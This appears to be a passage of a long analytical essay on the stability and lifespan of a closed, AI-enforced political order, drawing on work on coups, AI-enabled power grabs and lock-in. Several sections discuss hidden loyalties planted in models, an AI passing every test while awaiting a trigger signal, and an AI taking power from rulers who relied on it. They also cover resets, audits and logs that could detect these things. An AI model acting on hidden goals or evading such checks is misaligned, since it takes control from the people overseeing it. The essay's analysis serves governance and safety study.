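The insiders came from each leader's inner circle, government or security forces. Most of these leaders therefore had more to fear from their colleagues than from the public.

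That had begun to change by 2012. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* (2014), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than a tenth in the decade to 2012. The share who fell during revolts rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War. These percentages aren't comparable with Svolik's because they cover every way autocrats leave office, including constitutional ones.

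Coups have probably declined partly because there are fewer military regimes. Another likely reason is that Western countries began suspending aid after coups against elected governments, which made seizing power less attractive. If a settlement covered the whole world, there would be no outside government to suspend aid, so the risk of a coup by insiders might rise again.

But a coup can remove a ruler without ending the order. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 10 per cent of successful coups, compared with 45 per cent of the revolts that toppled a leader. Someone who seized control of a closed AI order would probably want to keep newcomers out too. The struggle for control may threaten stability more than the change of ruler, since a losing faction could leak a model or ask an excluded state for help.

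### When allies can no longer resist

Few dictators can govern alone, so they rely on generals, party leaders or wealthy families. These allies' only effective protection against a ruler who wants more power is the threat to remove him. Svolik explains how a ruler can gradually escape that threat.

Suppose an ally gets 10 by staying loyal, 30 from a successful rebellion and −20 from a failed one (the numbers are invented). Rebelling is the better choice only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. It is currently 58 per cent, so the ally stays loyal. The ruler then replaces a few commanders, which cuts the ally's payoff from loyalty to 8 and the chance of a successful rebellion to 50 per cent. The ally still stays loyal, because rebelling would now require a chance above 56 per cent. A second reshuffle cuts the payoff from loyalty to 5, which lowers the required chance to 50 per cent,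 but the actual chance falls to 35 per cent.

An ally who saw both reshuffles coming would rebel at the start, because rebelling then is worth 9 and waiting leads to 5. But the first reshuffle might be innocent, and the secrecy of authoritarian politics makes it hard for allies to tell. Svolik calls rulers who get through this process established autocrats. He expects them to be rare and to lose power mostly for reasons unrelated to their allies. For example, Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, and Muammar Gaddafi fell to an uprising.

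Replacing the officers of a human army takes time and alarms those who remain, but a ruler might be able to change whose orders an AI army follows with a single software update. Partners in a closed power structure should probably worry more about who can make that update than about how they divide the wealth.

### Coups that need fewer people

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI loyal to him personally. A developer could build hidden loyalties into its models, which would act on those loyalties only after governments came to depend on the models. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

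A closed order uses tiered access and secrecy about frontier models to keep the best AI to itself. This is also a risk to the order, because the better it keeps newcomers out, the fewer people have AI good enough to resist an insider who turns on the rest.

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, said that AI changes the problem because anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a company like Amazon currently needs the cooperation of many other people, who can refuse. In Romania in 1989, as Svolik recounts, the army stopped using force against protesters once the protests had spread across the country, and within three days the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest. An army of obedient machines would have continued to use force against the protesters.

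A ruler who uses AI for enforcement and no longer needs supporters is safer from generals and soldiers, but plotters with the right access to that AI don't need supporters either. If a coup takes twenty people, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of informing on the others, the plot stays secret 36 per cent of the time. With three people, that rises to 86 per cent. The plotters would also gain more by succeeding. A general who captured the presidential palace still had to win over the rest of the army, whereas someone who captured the enforcing AI would also get obedient police and soldiers.

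AI may leave fewer insiders who can threaten a ruler but make each one more dangerous. These insiders would include engineers who can change the AI system's instructions, security staff who control its passwords and people who train its successor.

The AI itself could be the most dangerous insider. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and couldn't easily use people to control it, which would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. For example, a ruler who had replaced his soldiers with AI because they might disobey would have no soldiers to use against the AI if it disobeyed.

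### What companies did about limits in 2026

The leading companies have mostly been willing to slow down only if their competitors do too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

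In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. A company gives up some privacy by admitting evaluators, but it could lose its lead by slowing down alone. Both companies made the less risky promise first. Amodei also rejected his employees' suggestion that Anthropic stop without its rivals, which fits the same pattern.

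Meta has shown more interest in keeping AI open. In August, it released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged the United States to lower barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). The following month, he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Zuckerberg may sincerely favour openness, but Meta is also trying to catch up, which gives it a commercial reason to give away what the leading companies sell. Either way, its open releases would weaken any settlement based on filtered access.

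Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would risk little more than embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The accord is some evidence that incumbents can agree on how to supervise themselves, but much weaker evidence that they would accept limits on what they build.

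Critics would object that binding rules protect the companies already at the top. A safety audit costing 20 million dollars a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company earning 20 billion, but 40 per cent at one earning 50 million. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds could have a similar effect even if they are sensible.

Regulators could reduce this problem by charging companies in proportion to their revenue and exempting developers of weak models. They would find it much harder to answer a newcomer who can pay for the audit, passes the same tests and still can't get a licence. That newcomer could reasonably claim that the rule protects incumbents, and would probably find legislators and investors who agreed. A closed order therefore has more trouble with competent, law-abiding challengers than a strict but open licensing system would.

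### What the public could still withhold

Hadshar's main worry about the public is that AI would take away the value of its labour. A government can imprison workers, but it can't simply confiscate their ability to work, so they have something to bargain with. Suppose half of all workers go on strike. If people do 80 per cent of the work an economy depends on, the strike stops 40 per cent of it. If AI does 95 per cent and people do only 5 per cent, the same strike stops 2.5 per cent.

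Governments might also come to depend on revenue from AI companies instead of their citizens' taxes. Hadshar compares this to the resource curse in oil-rich autocracies, where rulers with their own source of money have less reason to care what people want.

She doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish voting. In the future she describes, political parties use biased AI from large technology companies to help choose candidates, who compete to offer the best state handouts. Voters are happy because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and shapes what people believe.

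Almost everyone outside that group would lose power, but Hadshar suggests they might let this happen because they don't notice, are distracted by war or unemployment, or get rich enough not to mind. Change could also be too fast for them to organise. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. A court that takes a year to hear a case would be too slow to stop a takeover at that pace.

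If this is right, the public is most able to challenge a closed order while incumbents are still building it. An order that survives its first years might face little public pressure, even if people dislike it.

### Whether secure rulers would be kind

The public would need less leverage if its rulers treated it well anyway. Herd and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it debate whether rulers would do so in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026).

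Herd argues that secure power would make most rulers kinder. He thinks circumstances strongly shape people's behaviour and even their character, and that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. Past rulers risked torture or death if they lost power, and their advisers had good reasons to flatter them. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he blames many of the deaths under dictatorships on bad information. One Soviet official, for example, assured Khrushchev that his region could triple its meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed. In his view, a ruler with an honest superintelligence could avoid such mistakes, would fear nobody and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing.

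cousin_it replies that rulers have usually treated people worse when they had more power over them. Leopold II was good to Belgians while his regime brutalised the Congolese. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need to exploit anyone to get it. But being unnecessary can be dangerous too. The early United States, cousin_it points out, didn't need Native Americans for their labour. Herd's answer is that it wanted their land, which a ruler with whole galaxies to settle would not need to take.

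Herd's explanation fits abuses that rulers commit for profit better than abuses by a ruler who wants to impose a religion or be admired, because no amount of wealth would satisfy those desires. One commenter notes that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. Herd accepts this concern but expects a ruler to win more approval by making people happy than by hurting them. His argument also requires the ruler to want the truth. He thinks a superintelligence would flatter its owner only on request, but cousin_it expects rulers to prefer a yes-man.

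Even if Herd is right about human nature, his odds leave a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a truly horrible ruler, which outsiders might not accept. Suppose an outsider values life under a good ruler at 10 and life under a horrible one at −200. Accepting the order is worth 7.9 at a 1 per cent risk and −11 at a 10 per cent risk. Within Herd's range, then, some outsiders would accept the order and others would fight, depending on the risk they expect. Outsiders would also have to give up their means of resistance before finding out which kind of ruler they had, because on Herd's account rulers become kinder only once they are secure.

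He isn't optimistic about several rival rulers either, because he expects competition to make them worse. cousin_it goes further and argues that the rulers who care least about ordinary people will win because they waste nothing on them. Whether they would win depends on how much the more generous rulers give away. If two rivals otherwise grow equally fast but one gives away 1 per cent of its resources each year, it will still have about 90 per cent of the other's resources after ten years and 61 per cent after fifty. It seems a ruler could keep giving that much for a while, unless a small advantage is enough to win a war.

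### Whether people need to be able to threaten the powerful

cousin_it would rather spread AI among many people, partly so that they could resist the powerful on a small scale. The commenter on *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* who credited firearms with giving ordinary people a say goes further, arguing that labour alone was never enough to protect people, because a slave in a diamond mine is economically valuable too. The commenter points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons protect the government from foreigners while its citizens have nothing comparable to protect them from the government.

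Labour does seem to give the public some leverage, since strikes have won concessions in many countries without anyone threatening to kill an employer. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research showing that peaceful protest movements are more likely to succeed than violent ones, because they attract more people and persuade officials and soldiers to change sides. cousin_it's example of India, where famines ended after British rule, may show the value of elections more than the value of weapons.

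If protests succeed mainly by winning over soldiers, the public's outlook is worse under a closed AI order, because protests will stop working once machines replace the soldiers. The commenter may therefore be right about the future despite being largely wrong about the past. Weapons powerful enough to threaten a superintelligent state would probably also endanger everyone nearby, and that danger was the original reason for excluding newcomers.

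Weaker AI might still help people resist. Herd considers an analogy with privately owned guns, which can't defeat an army but can make oppression harder. He doubts that it would hold for long, because a superintelligence could control how the public hears about any resistance and keep people's sacrifices from inspiring others. cousin_it expects most people's AI to be useful for self-reliance and small acts of defiance while larger systems stop major attacks. Herd points out that whoever runs those systems could also use them to suppress that defiance.

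The two disagree less about policy than the debate suggests. Both would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, or that any that is built follow human morality instead of one person's orders. Herd expects the leaders of the AI race to decide when AI has become too dangerous for broad access, and thinks the decision will probably fall to the US president.

### Remedies and their weak points

Sharing the benefits is the simplest way to make a closed order more acceptable. Incumbents could guarantee everyone an income or give them shares in AI companies. A generous income gives people less reason to rebel, but it gives them no power if the incumbents can stop it. Whoever runs the payment system could also use it to punish opponents. Shares are somewhat harder to take away than an income if courts still enforce property rights. They also give outsiders votes that a newcomer could buy, so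 incumbents who wanted to keep newcomers out would probably offer shares without votes.

Dividing control of the enforcing AI does more to protect people from a bad ruler, but the protection depends heavily on how control is divided. Suppose each of five members has an independent 5 per cent chance of being someone who would abuse absolute power. If any member can seize the system alone, one abusive member is enough, and the chance of having at least one is 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single ruler. If the system obeys only a majority, at least three members would have to be abusive, and the chance of that is about 0.1 per cent. Herd similarly says that a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, as long as its AI gives members nothing to gain from a power struggle.

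A majority rule protects nobody if one member can secretly change it. Svolik argues that formal bodies such as China's Politburo Standing Committee help rulers share power because regular meetings and clear rules make violations easier to spot. Members of a ruling group that relies on AI enforcement could similarly keep a shared log of every instruction to the AI system and every change to its software. One commenter half-seriously suggests putting the servers on the Moon, where secret tampering would be difficult. Each member who holds a key to the system would still be a target for bribery, blackmail and theft, and in a group of five, three members could vote to expel the other two.

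Control could also be spread across institutions and countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend distributing data centres and the chip supply chain among democracies and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, as well as the executive, to have access to frontier models. She also favours an international body that contracts with several competing developers, as Intelsat did for satellites, over one that runs a single giant project.

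These measures give more people the means to resist an insider, but they also give thieves more places to steal a model and governments more data centres to seize. They work only if the systems are also independent of one another. If a legislature, a court and an army all use the same model, and it has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden loyalty, there is a 10 per cent chance that all three are compromised at once. With three independently developed models carrying the same risk, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent. That variety would be hard to achieve in a closed order with very few developers.

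Independent auditors could check a model for hidden loyalties before governments adopt it. They would need access to its weights, training data and instructions, which would make them targets for spies, and a corrupt auditor could approve a model with a hidden loyalty. Hadshar warns that measures aimed at particular power grabs could make a different actor more likely to succeed. For example, auditing companies for hidden loyalties wouldn't stop a president who openly ordered AI to obey him, and might help him by removing his rivals. Auditors would therefore need to inspect government systems too, and report to someone the president couldn't dismiss.

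Developers could also train military and police AI to refuse illegal orders. This would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide, and might improve on it, because every copy would refuse at once. Rulers are unlikely to welcome such training. As an example, cousin_it cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government in any way.

An AI that refuses illegal orders would also need accurate information about the law. An attacker could use a forged court ruling to make it refuse legitimate orders during a crisis. A ruler with a loyal legislature could first make it legal to arrest opponents or cancel an election. Requiring the AI to follow a written constitution would be a stronger safeguard, but a ruler who could retrain the AI could remove that requirement. To prevent this, any change to what the AI refuses would need approval from people the ruler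 doesn't control, such as judges and opposition parties, and they would need to act before machines replaced the soldiers.

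## How long such an order could last

An order that survives its first decades could still fail later. Past empires have all ended, usually within a few centuries. But some writers think AI could remove most of the causes of such collapses, so that an order established this century might last for millions of years, an extreme case of lock-in.

### The arithmetic of survival

If an order has the same chance h of failing each year, its chance of lasting t years is

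(1 − h)^t,

and its median life is about 0.69 / h years.

| Yearly chance of failure | Median life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% |

A 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk of about one in ten million.

An order with a 0.1 per cent risk of ending each year will probably survive its first century, and so will one with a 0.01 per cent risk. Surviving a century is therefore weak evidence of which risk an order faces, although the median lifespan is more than 6,000 years longer at the lower risk.

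Uncertainty about the yearly risk that the order will end also makes it more likely to last a very long time than the average risk would suggest. If that risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, the average is about 0.5 per cent. An order with a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent would have a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. But when the two possible risks are considered separately, the overall chance is about 45 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where the risk is low. So someone who thinks a permanent order is probably impossible, but isn't sure, should still take the possibility seriously.

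### How long states have lasted

Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. They lasted about 220 years on average, and their lifetimes fitted a constant yearly risk of collapse, meaning that an old empire was as likely to fall in the next year as a new one. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same pattern in 168 empires, with an average life of 298 years and a median of 210. The average implies a yearly risk of about a third of one per cent. At that rate, about six of the 168 should have lasted 1,000 years, and five did. A closed AI order would need a yearly risk about 30 times lower to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

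Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) instead found, in *The vulnerability of aging states*, that among hundreds of premodern states, a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity or institutions that extract wealth from the population may have gradually weakened these states. Kohler, one of the researchers, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, and that whether they bring a state down depends on conditions inside it.

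If closed AI orders become more likely to fail as they age, their early years will make them look more durable than they are. For example, suppose the yearly risk of failure starts at 0.1 per cent, rises evenly to 0.5 per cent over 200 years and then stays there. The median life would be about 219 years, but an observer who assumed that the initial risk would stay constant would predict 693.

The studies are hard to reconcile. Ciliberti points out that his statistical test fails to rule out a constant risk of collapse but doesn't prove that the risk is constant. The average risk could also stay flat even if every state was getting weaker with age, because fragile states fall early and leave the sturdier ones behind.

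Researchers also have to decide what counts as an ending. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Scheffer and colleagues count anything from a new ruling elite to the loss of government, written records and much of the population, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). A closed AI order could survive many of the milder endings, just as it could survive a coup.

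### How AI could preserve an order

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that such an order could last a very long time. It assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but doesn't assume superintelligence. The argument has four steps.

AI could help such an order last by preserving its rules. Written laws leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible how it applies to a new technology. An institution could train an AI to understand its rules and their purpose, discuss thousands of difficult cases with it, and save a copy. Centuries later, officials could start up that copy and ask whether, for example, a new kind of computer falls under an old ban on building AI.

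The second is to protect the stored information from damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks, the majority of three copies will be wrong 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread copies around the world and replace any it lost.

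The third is to have AI carry out the rules faithfully. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than making AI safe in general, because a dominant institution could ban competing systems and test its own with slow, expensive methods. Two rival incumbents might not be able to do that, since each would worry about falling behind.

Even a well-designed AI might change its values as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise the others, and give important decisions to several fresh copies that had each been shown the evidence in a different order. A majority vote would remove random drift, but it wouldn't help if the same argument persuaded every copy. An institution that feared this could stop its AI from considering such arguments, or stop philosophical and technological progress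 altogether.

The last step is to stop challengers, and for this Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumber people, and could in principle assign one to watch each person. They estimate that renting computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's cost about 10 dollars an hour in 2022. Watching eight billion people at that price would cost about 700 trillion dollars a year, roughly seven times the world's annual output. If computation became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 7 per cent of that output, and to a smaller share if the world grew richer. They think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building powerful weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

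Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about preserving information and preventing disruption, and less sure that AI would stay faithful. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. But they claim only that this is feasible, and don't argue that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

The argument also assumes a government that is already dominant, and the incumbents in most proposed settlements are not. It gives good reason to expect that a lone world government would last a long time, but it doesn't show that rival incumbents could gain that dominance or share it.

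In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in as a weak point of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He called his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report backed it up. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, although its claims about AI that nobody has built still can't be tested.

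### From a temporary lead to permanent power

MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that events this century could have path-dependent effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future. An outcome is path-dependent if it could easily have been different had earlier events gone another way. He doesn't think the constant upheaval of past centuries counts strongly against this, because an unpredictable period can still end in a lasting state, just as a roulette ball settles in one slot after the wheel stops spinning.

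Part of MacAskill's reasoning is that people who want to control the future have always died and left it to others with different values. AI could change that. He suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him. Future rulers might also design the people and AI systems that come after them to support the regime sincerely, so that the population would hardly need watching.

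Incumbents might not need a world government to stay in power. MacAskill describes two countries that agree to a treaty and build all their military and police AI to enforce it. Each would have to verify that the other's systems were loyal to the treaty, which would probably require much better ways of interpreting an AI's internal workings. If verification worked, the two countries would not have to trust each other's promises. This scenario is the most relevant to a settlement between the United States and China.

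Rulers could secure their power in stages. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a government could hold power permanently depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the government always has a 95 per cent chance of getting through a period. It would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving the first ten periods, which would cover 10,230 years, far longer than any empire has lasted. But its chance of survival would keep shrinking towards zero with each further period. If the risk instead halved each time, from 5 per cent to 2.5 and then 1.25, the government would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever. Rulers who want permanent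 power therefore have to keep reducing the risk in each new period, even as the periods get longer.

MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He expects events this century to remove only about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be.

### Why AI could also shorten an order's life

Faster technological progress could bring more crises each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speed-up to living through the last hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, because people and institutions would stay almost as slow as they are now. If an empire's risk of ending depends on the amount of technological change rather than the number of years that pass, that speed-up would raise the yearly risk in Ciliberti's data from a third of one per cent to over 3 per cent and cut the median lifespan to about 20 years.

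New inventions might endanger such an order only temporarily, because this risk disappears once society has discovered nearly everything it can, a stage MacAskill calls technological maturity. Reaching that stage faster raises the total risk only if the order has too little time to respond to each invention. For example, if ten inventions could each bring down the order, and it has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each one, it has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving all ten, whether they arrive over thirty years or a thousand.

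Relying on AI could also make failures happen everywhere at once, because every copy of the enforcing AI would share the same flaw. In an old empire, a revolt in one province might never reach the others. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about whether anyone could destroy a dominant institution, because hacking a centralised system might cause worldwide damage that a hack couldn't cause in a more divided world.

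### An invention the rules don't cover

A closed order has to regulate the technologies its founders know about, such as large clusters of AI chips. Someone could later invent a way to gain power without them. The economist Noah Smith writes on his blog Noahpinion (2014) that China's Qing dynasty was very good at subduing southern China and the horse nomads of Central Asia, but collapsed when it faced the industrial revolution and seafaring empires. He uses the example to question whether a state's long life shows that it is durable. Each crisis a state survives is evidence of strength, but its institutions may also be getting less suited to the world around it.

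A closed AI order with no outside rivals would at least avoid the foreign part of the Qing's problem. It could also study new inventions before anyone else did. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that any technology could help a powerless faction overcome a coalition that already dominated the world. Their view is plausible for inventions that need factories or armies, but less so for a cheap weapon or a way to train powerful AI on ordinary computers. The order might not notice either of these until someone used it.

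The order could try to stop research everywhere. That might work for a long time if it controlled the whole world and if its members were willing to give up growth and new medicines.

### Succession and second thoughts

In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg studied the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. They found that reigns had a half-life of 10 years and were equally likely to end in any given year, however long they had already lasted. Many dynasties lasted much longer than their emperors because they usually managed to hand over power. An order that changed its ruler every 20 years would face 50 handovers in 1,000 years. For a 90 per cent chance of getting through all of them, each handover would need a 99.8 per cent chance of success.

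Scholars disagree about how much difference abolishing ageing would make. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power in other ways before they die of old age. If AI prevented coups and invasions, old age would account for a much larger share of the remaining risk, and abolishing ageing would matter more.

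The enforcing AI would also have successors. If its operators replaced it with a better model every year, they would have to check a thousand new models in a thousand years, and each replacement would need to be about 99.99 per cent reliable for the order to be likely to last. They could avoid this by never upgrading the AI, but a newcomer with a better model might eventually beat it.

Rulers who live for centuries might also change their minds. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd argues that decades or centuries of safety, criticism and honest advice would shape rulers' decisions more than the values they started with. He also thinks rulers would be reluctant to bind themselves, because they would lose some freedom. If he is right, rulers might stop excluding newcomers because they no longer saw any need to.

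MacAskill is more worried that rulers would deliberately give up the ability to change course. Someone who can edit their own beliefs might choose to be permanently certain about a religion or a political party, perhaps to prove their loyalty. A ruler who thinks fascists could take over one day might consider it reckless to leave the future open.

Rule by a committee can make an order less likely to open early than rule by one person, but more likely to open over a longer period. If each ruler has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of permanently deciding to admit newcomers, a single ruler has a 10 per cent chance of opening the order within a century and a 63 per cent chance within 1,000 years. If five rulers decide independently and a majority is enough, the chance is less than 1 per cent in the first century but 74 per cent within 1,000 years. In practice, committee members would influence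 one another, and any who still wanted to exclude newcomers might expel those who had changed their minds.

### Enforcers that stop obeying

An order that depends on AI for enforcement can last only if the AI keeps following the rules. Testing might not be enough to ensure this. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI could behave well in every test while waiting for a signal the testers can't produce, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that is very hard to solve but easy to check. They suggest supervising the AI more closely whenever it meets an input that testers couldn't have created, and examining its internal workings for signs of a hidden plan.

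Unlike a risk that recurs each year, a flaw present from the start sets a fixed limit on how likely the order is to last. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI has a hidden goal it will eventually act on, the incumbents' chance of keeping power indefinitely is at most 80 per cent, even if they eliminate every other danger. Years without trouble would be only weak evidence against such a flaw, because an AI waiting to act on a hidden goal would cause no trouble either.

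A disobedient AI might remove the incumbents and still keep the order closed. It would have a reason to continue blocking everyone else, since any other powerful AI would threaten it too.

### Settlements too distant to police

Newcomers could escape into space. The nearest star beyond the Sun is just over four light-years away, so news of a rebellion there would take more than four years to reach a government on Earth. The government's orders would take another four years to arrive, and a fleet would take longer. Even if the chance of an unauthorised departure were only 0.01 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over 10,000 years would be 63 per cent, and a single group that escaped could build a rival civilisation.

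Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the order could stop rivals from settling beyond its control by preventing unauthorised space launches until it had claimed every place they could go. Each expedition would carry AI with the same stored rules, so distant settlements could enforce them without waiting for instructions. If two settlements later interpreted the rules differently, they could resolve the disagreement by a procedure agreed before the expeditions left.

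This could happen quite soon after very advanced AI arrives. MacAskill cites an estimate that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to all the galaxies outside it, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. In *How to make the future better*, the next essay in his series, he notes that resources within the solar system alone could provide a billion times as much energy as sunlight brings to Earth. A country or company that seized those resources first could outgrow its rivals without having to fight.

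Once space is settled, how long the order lasts depends on whether star systems are easier to defend than to attack. If they are, the original division of space could last as long as civilisation does, and one settlement that abandoned the rules wouldn't endanger the others. But the incumbents also couldn't take a system from a newcomer who had arrived there first, so they would have to exclude newcomers before the expansion began. If attacking is easier, a single rebellious settlement could threaten all the rest. If each of 1,000 settlements had an independent 0.01 per cent chance of rebelling in a given century, the chance of at least one rebellion that century would be almost 10 per cent.

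Aliens could also threaten the order, and might already be stronger than it when the two first met. Finnveden and colleagues think any such meeting is probably billions of years away.

### Orders that change by their own rules

A political order can last a long time and still change. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that are stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. AI police could prevent a coup and still carry out the result of an election. If a constitution let two thirds of its members admit a new AI developer, a newcomer could join lawfully, and the order would then no longer be closed even though its constitution was still in force.

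An order closed to newcomers could also last because a dictator who could admit them at any time never wants to. MacAskill argues that definitions of lock-in based on whether change is possible miss this case. The dictator might still be persuaded to admit newcomers, whereas an AI built to enforce a fixed ban would keep enforcing it even if everyone alive wanted to lift it.

Historical evidence gives some support to the idea that flexible orders last longer. According to the University of Exeter's announcement of the study by Scheffer and colleagues, some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves" to do it. Flexibility should help most with inventions that the founders didn't foresee, because members could rewrite outdated rules instead of defending them.

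If an order's members can change its rules by vote, they can also vote to end voting. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance of this each year and it can't be reversed, there is a 63 per cent chance that voting will have ended permanently within 1,000 years. To stay open to change, the order therefore has to make permanent at least the rule that protects its members' power to change the others.

That protection could still become meaningless if rulers can design the population. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose preferences someone has chosen. If incumbents may create as many voters as they like and design them to dislike newcomers, they can keep the order closed through free and fair elections. To prevent this, the permanent rules would also have to limit who may create voters and what preferences the creators may give them.
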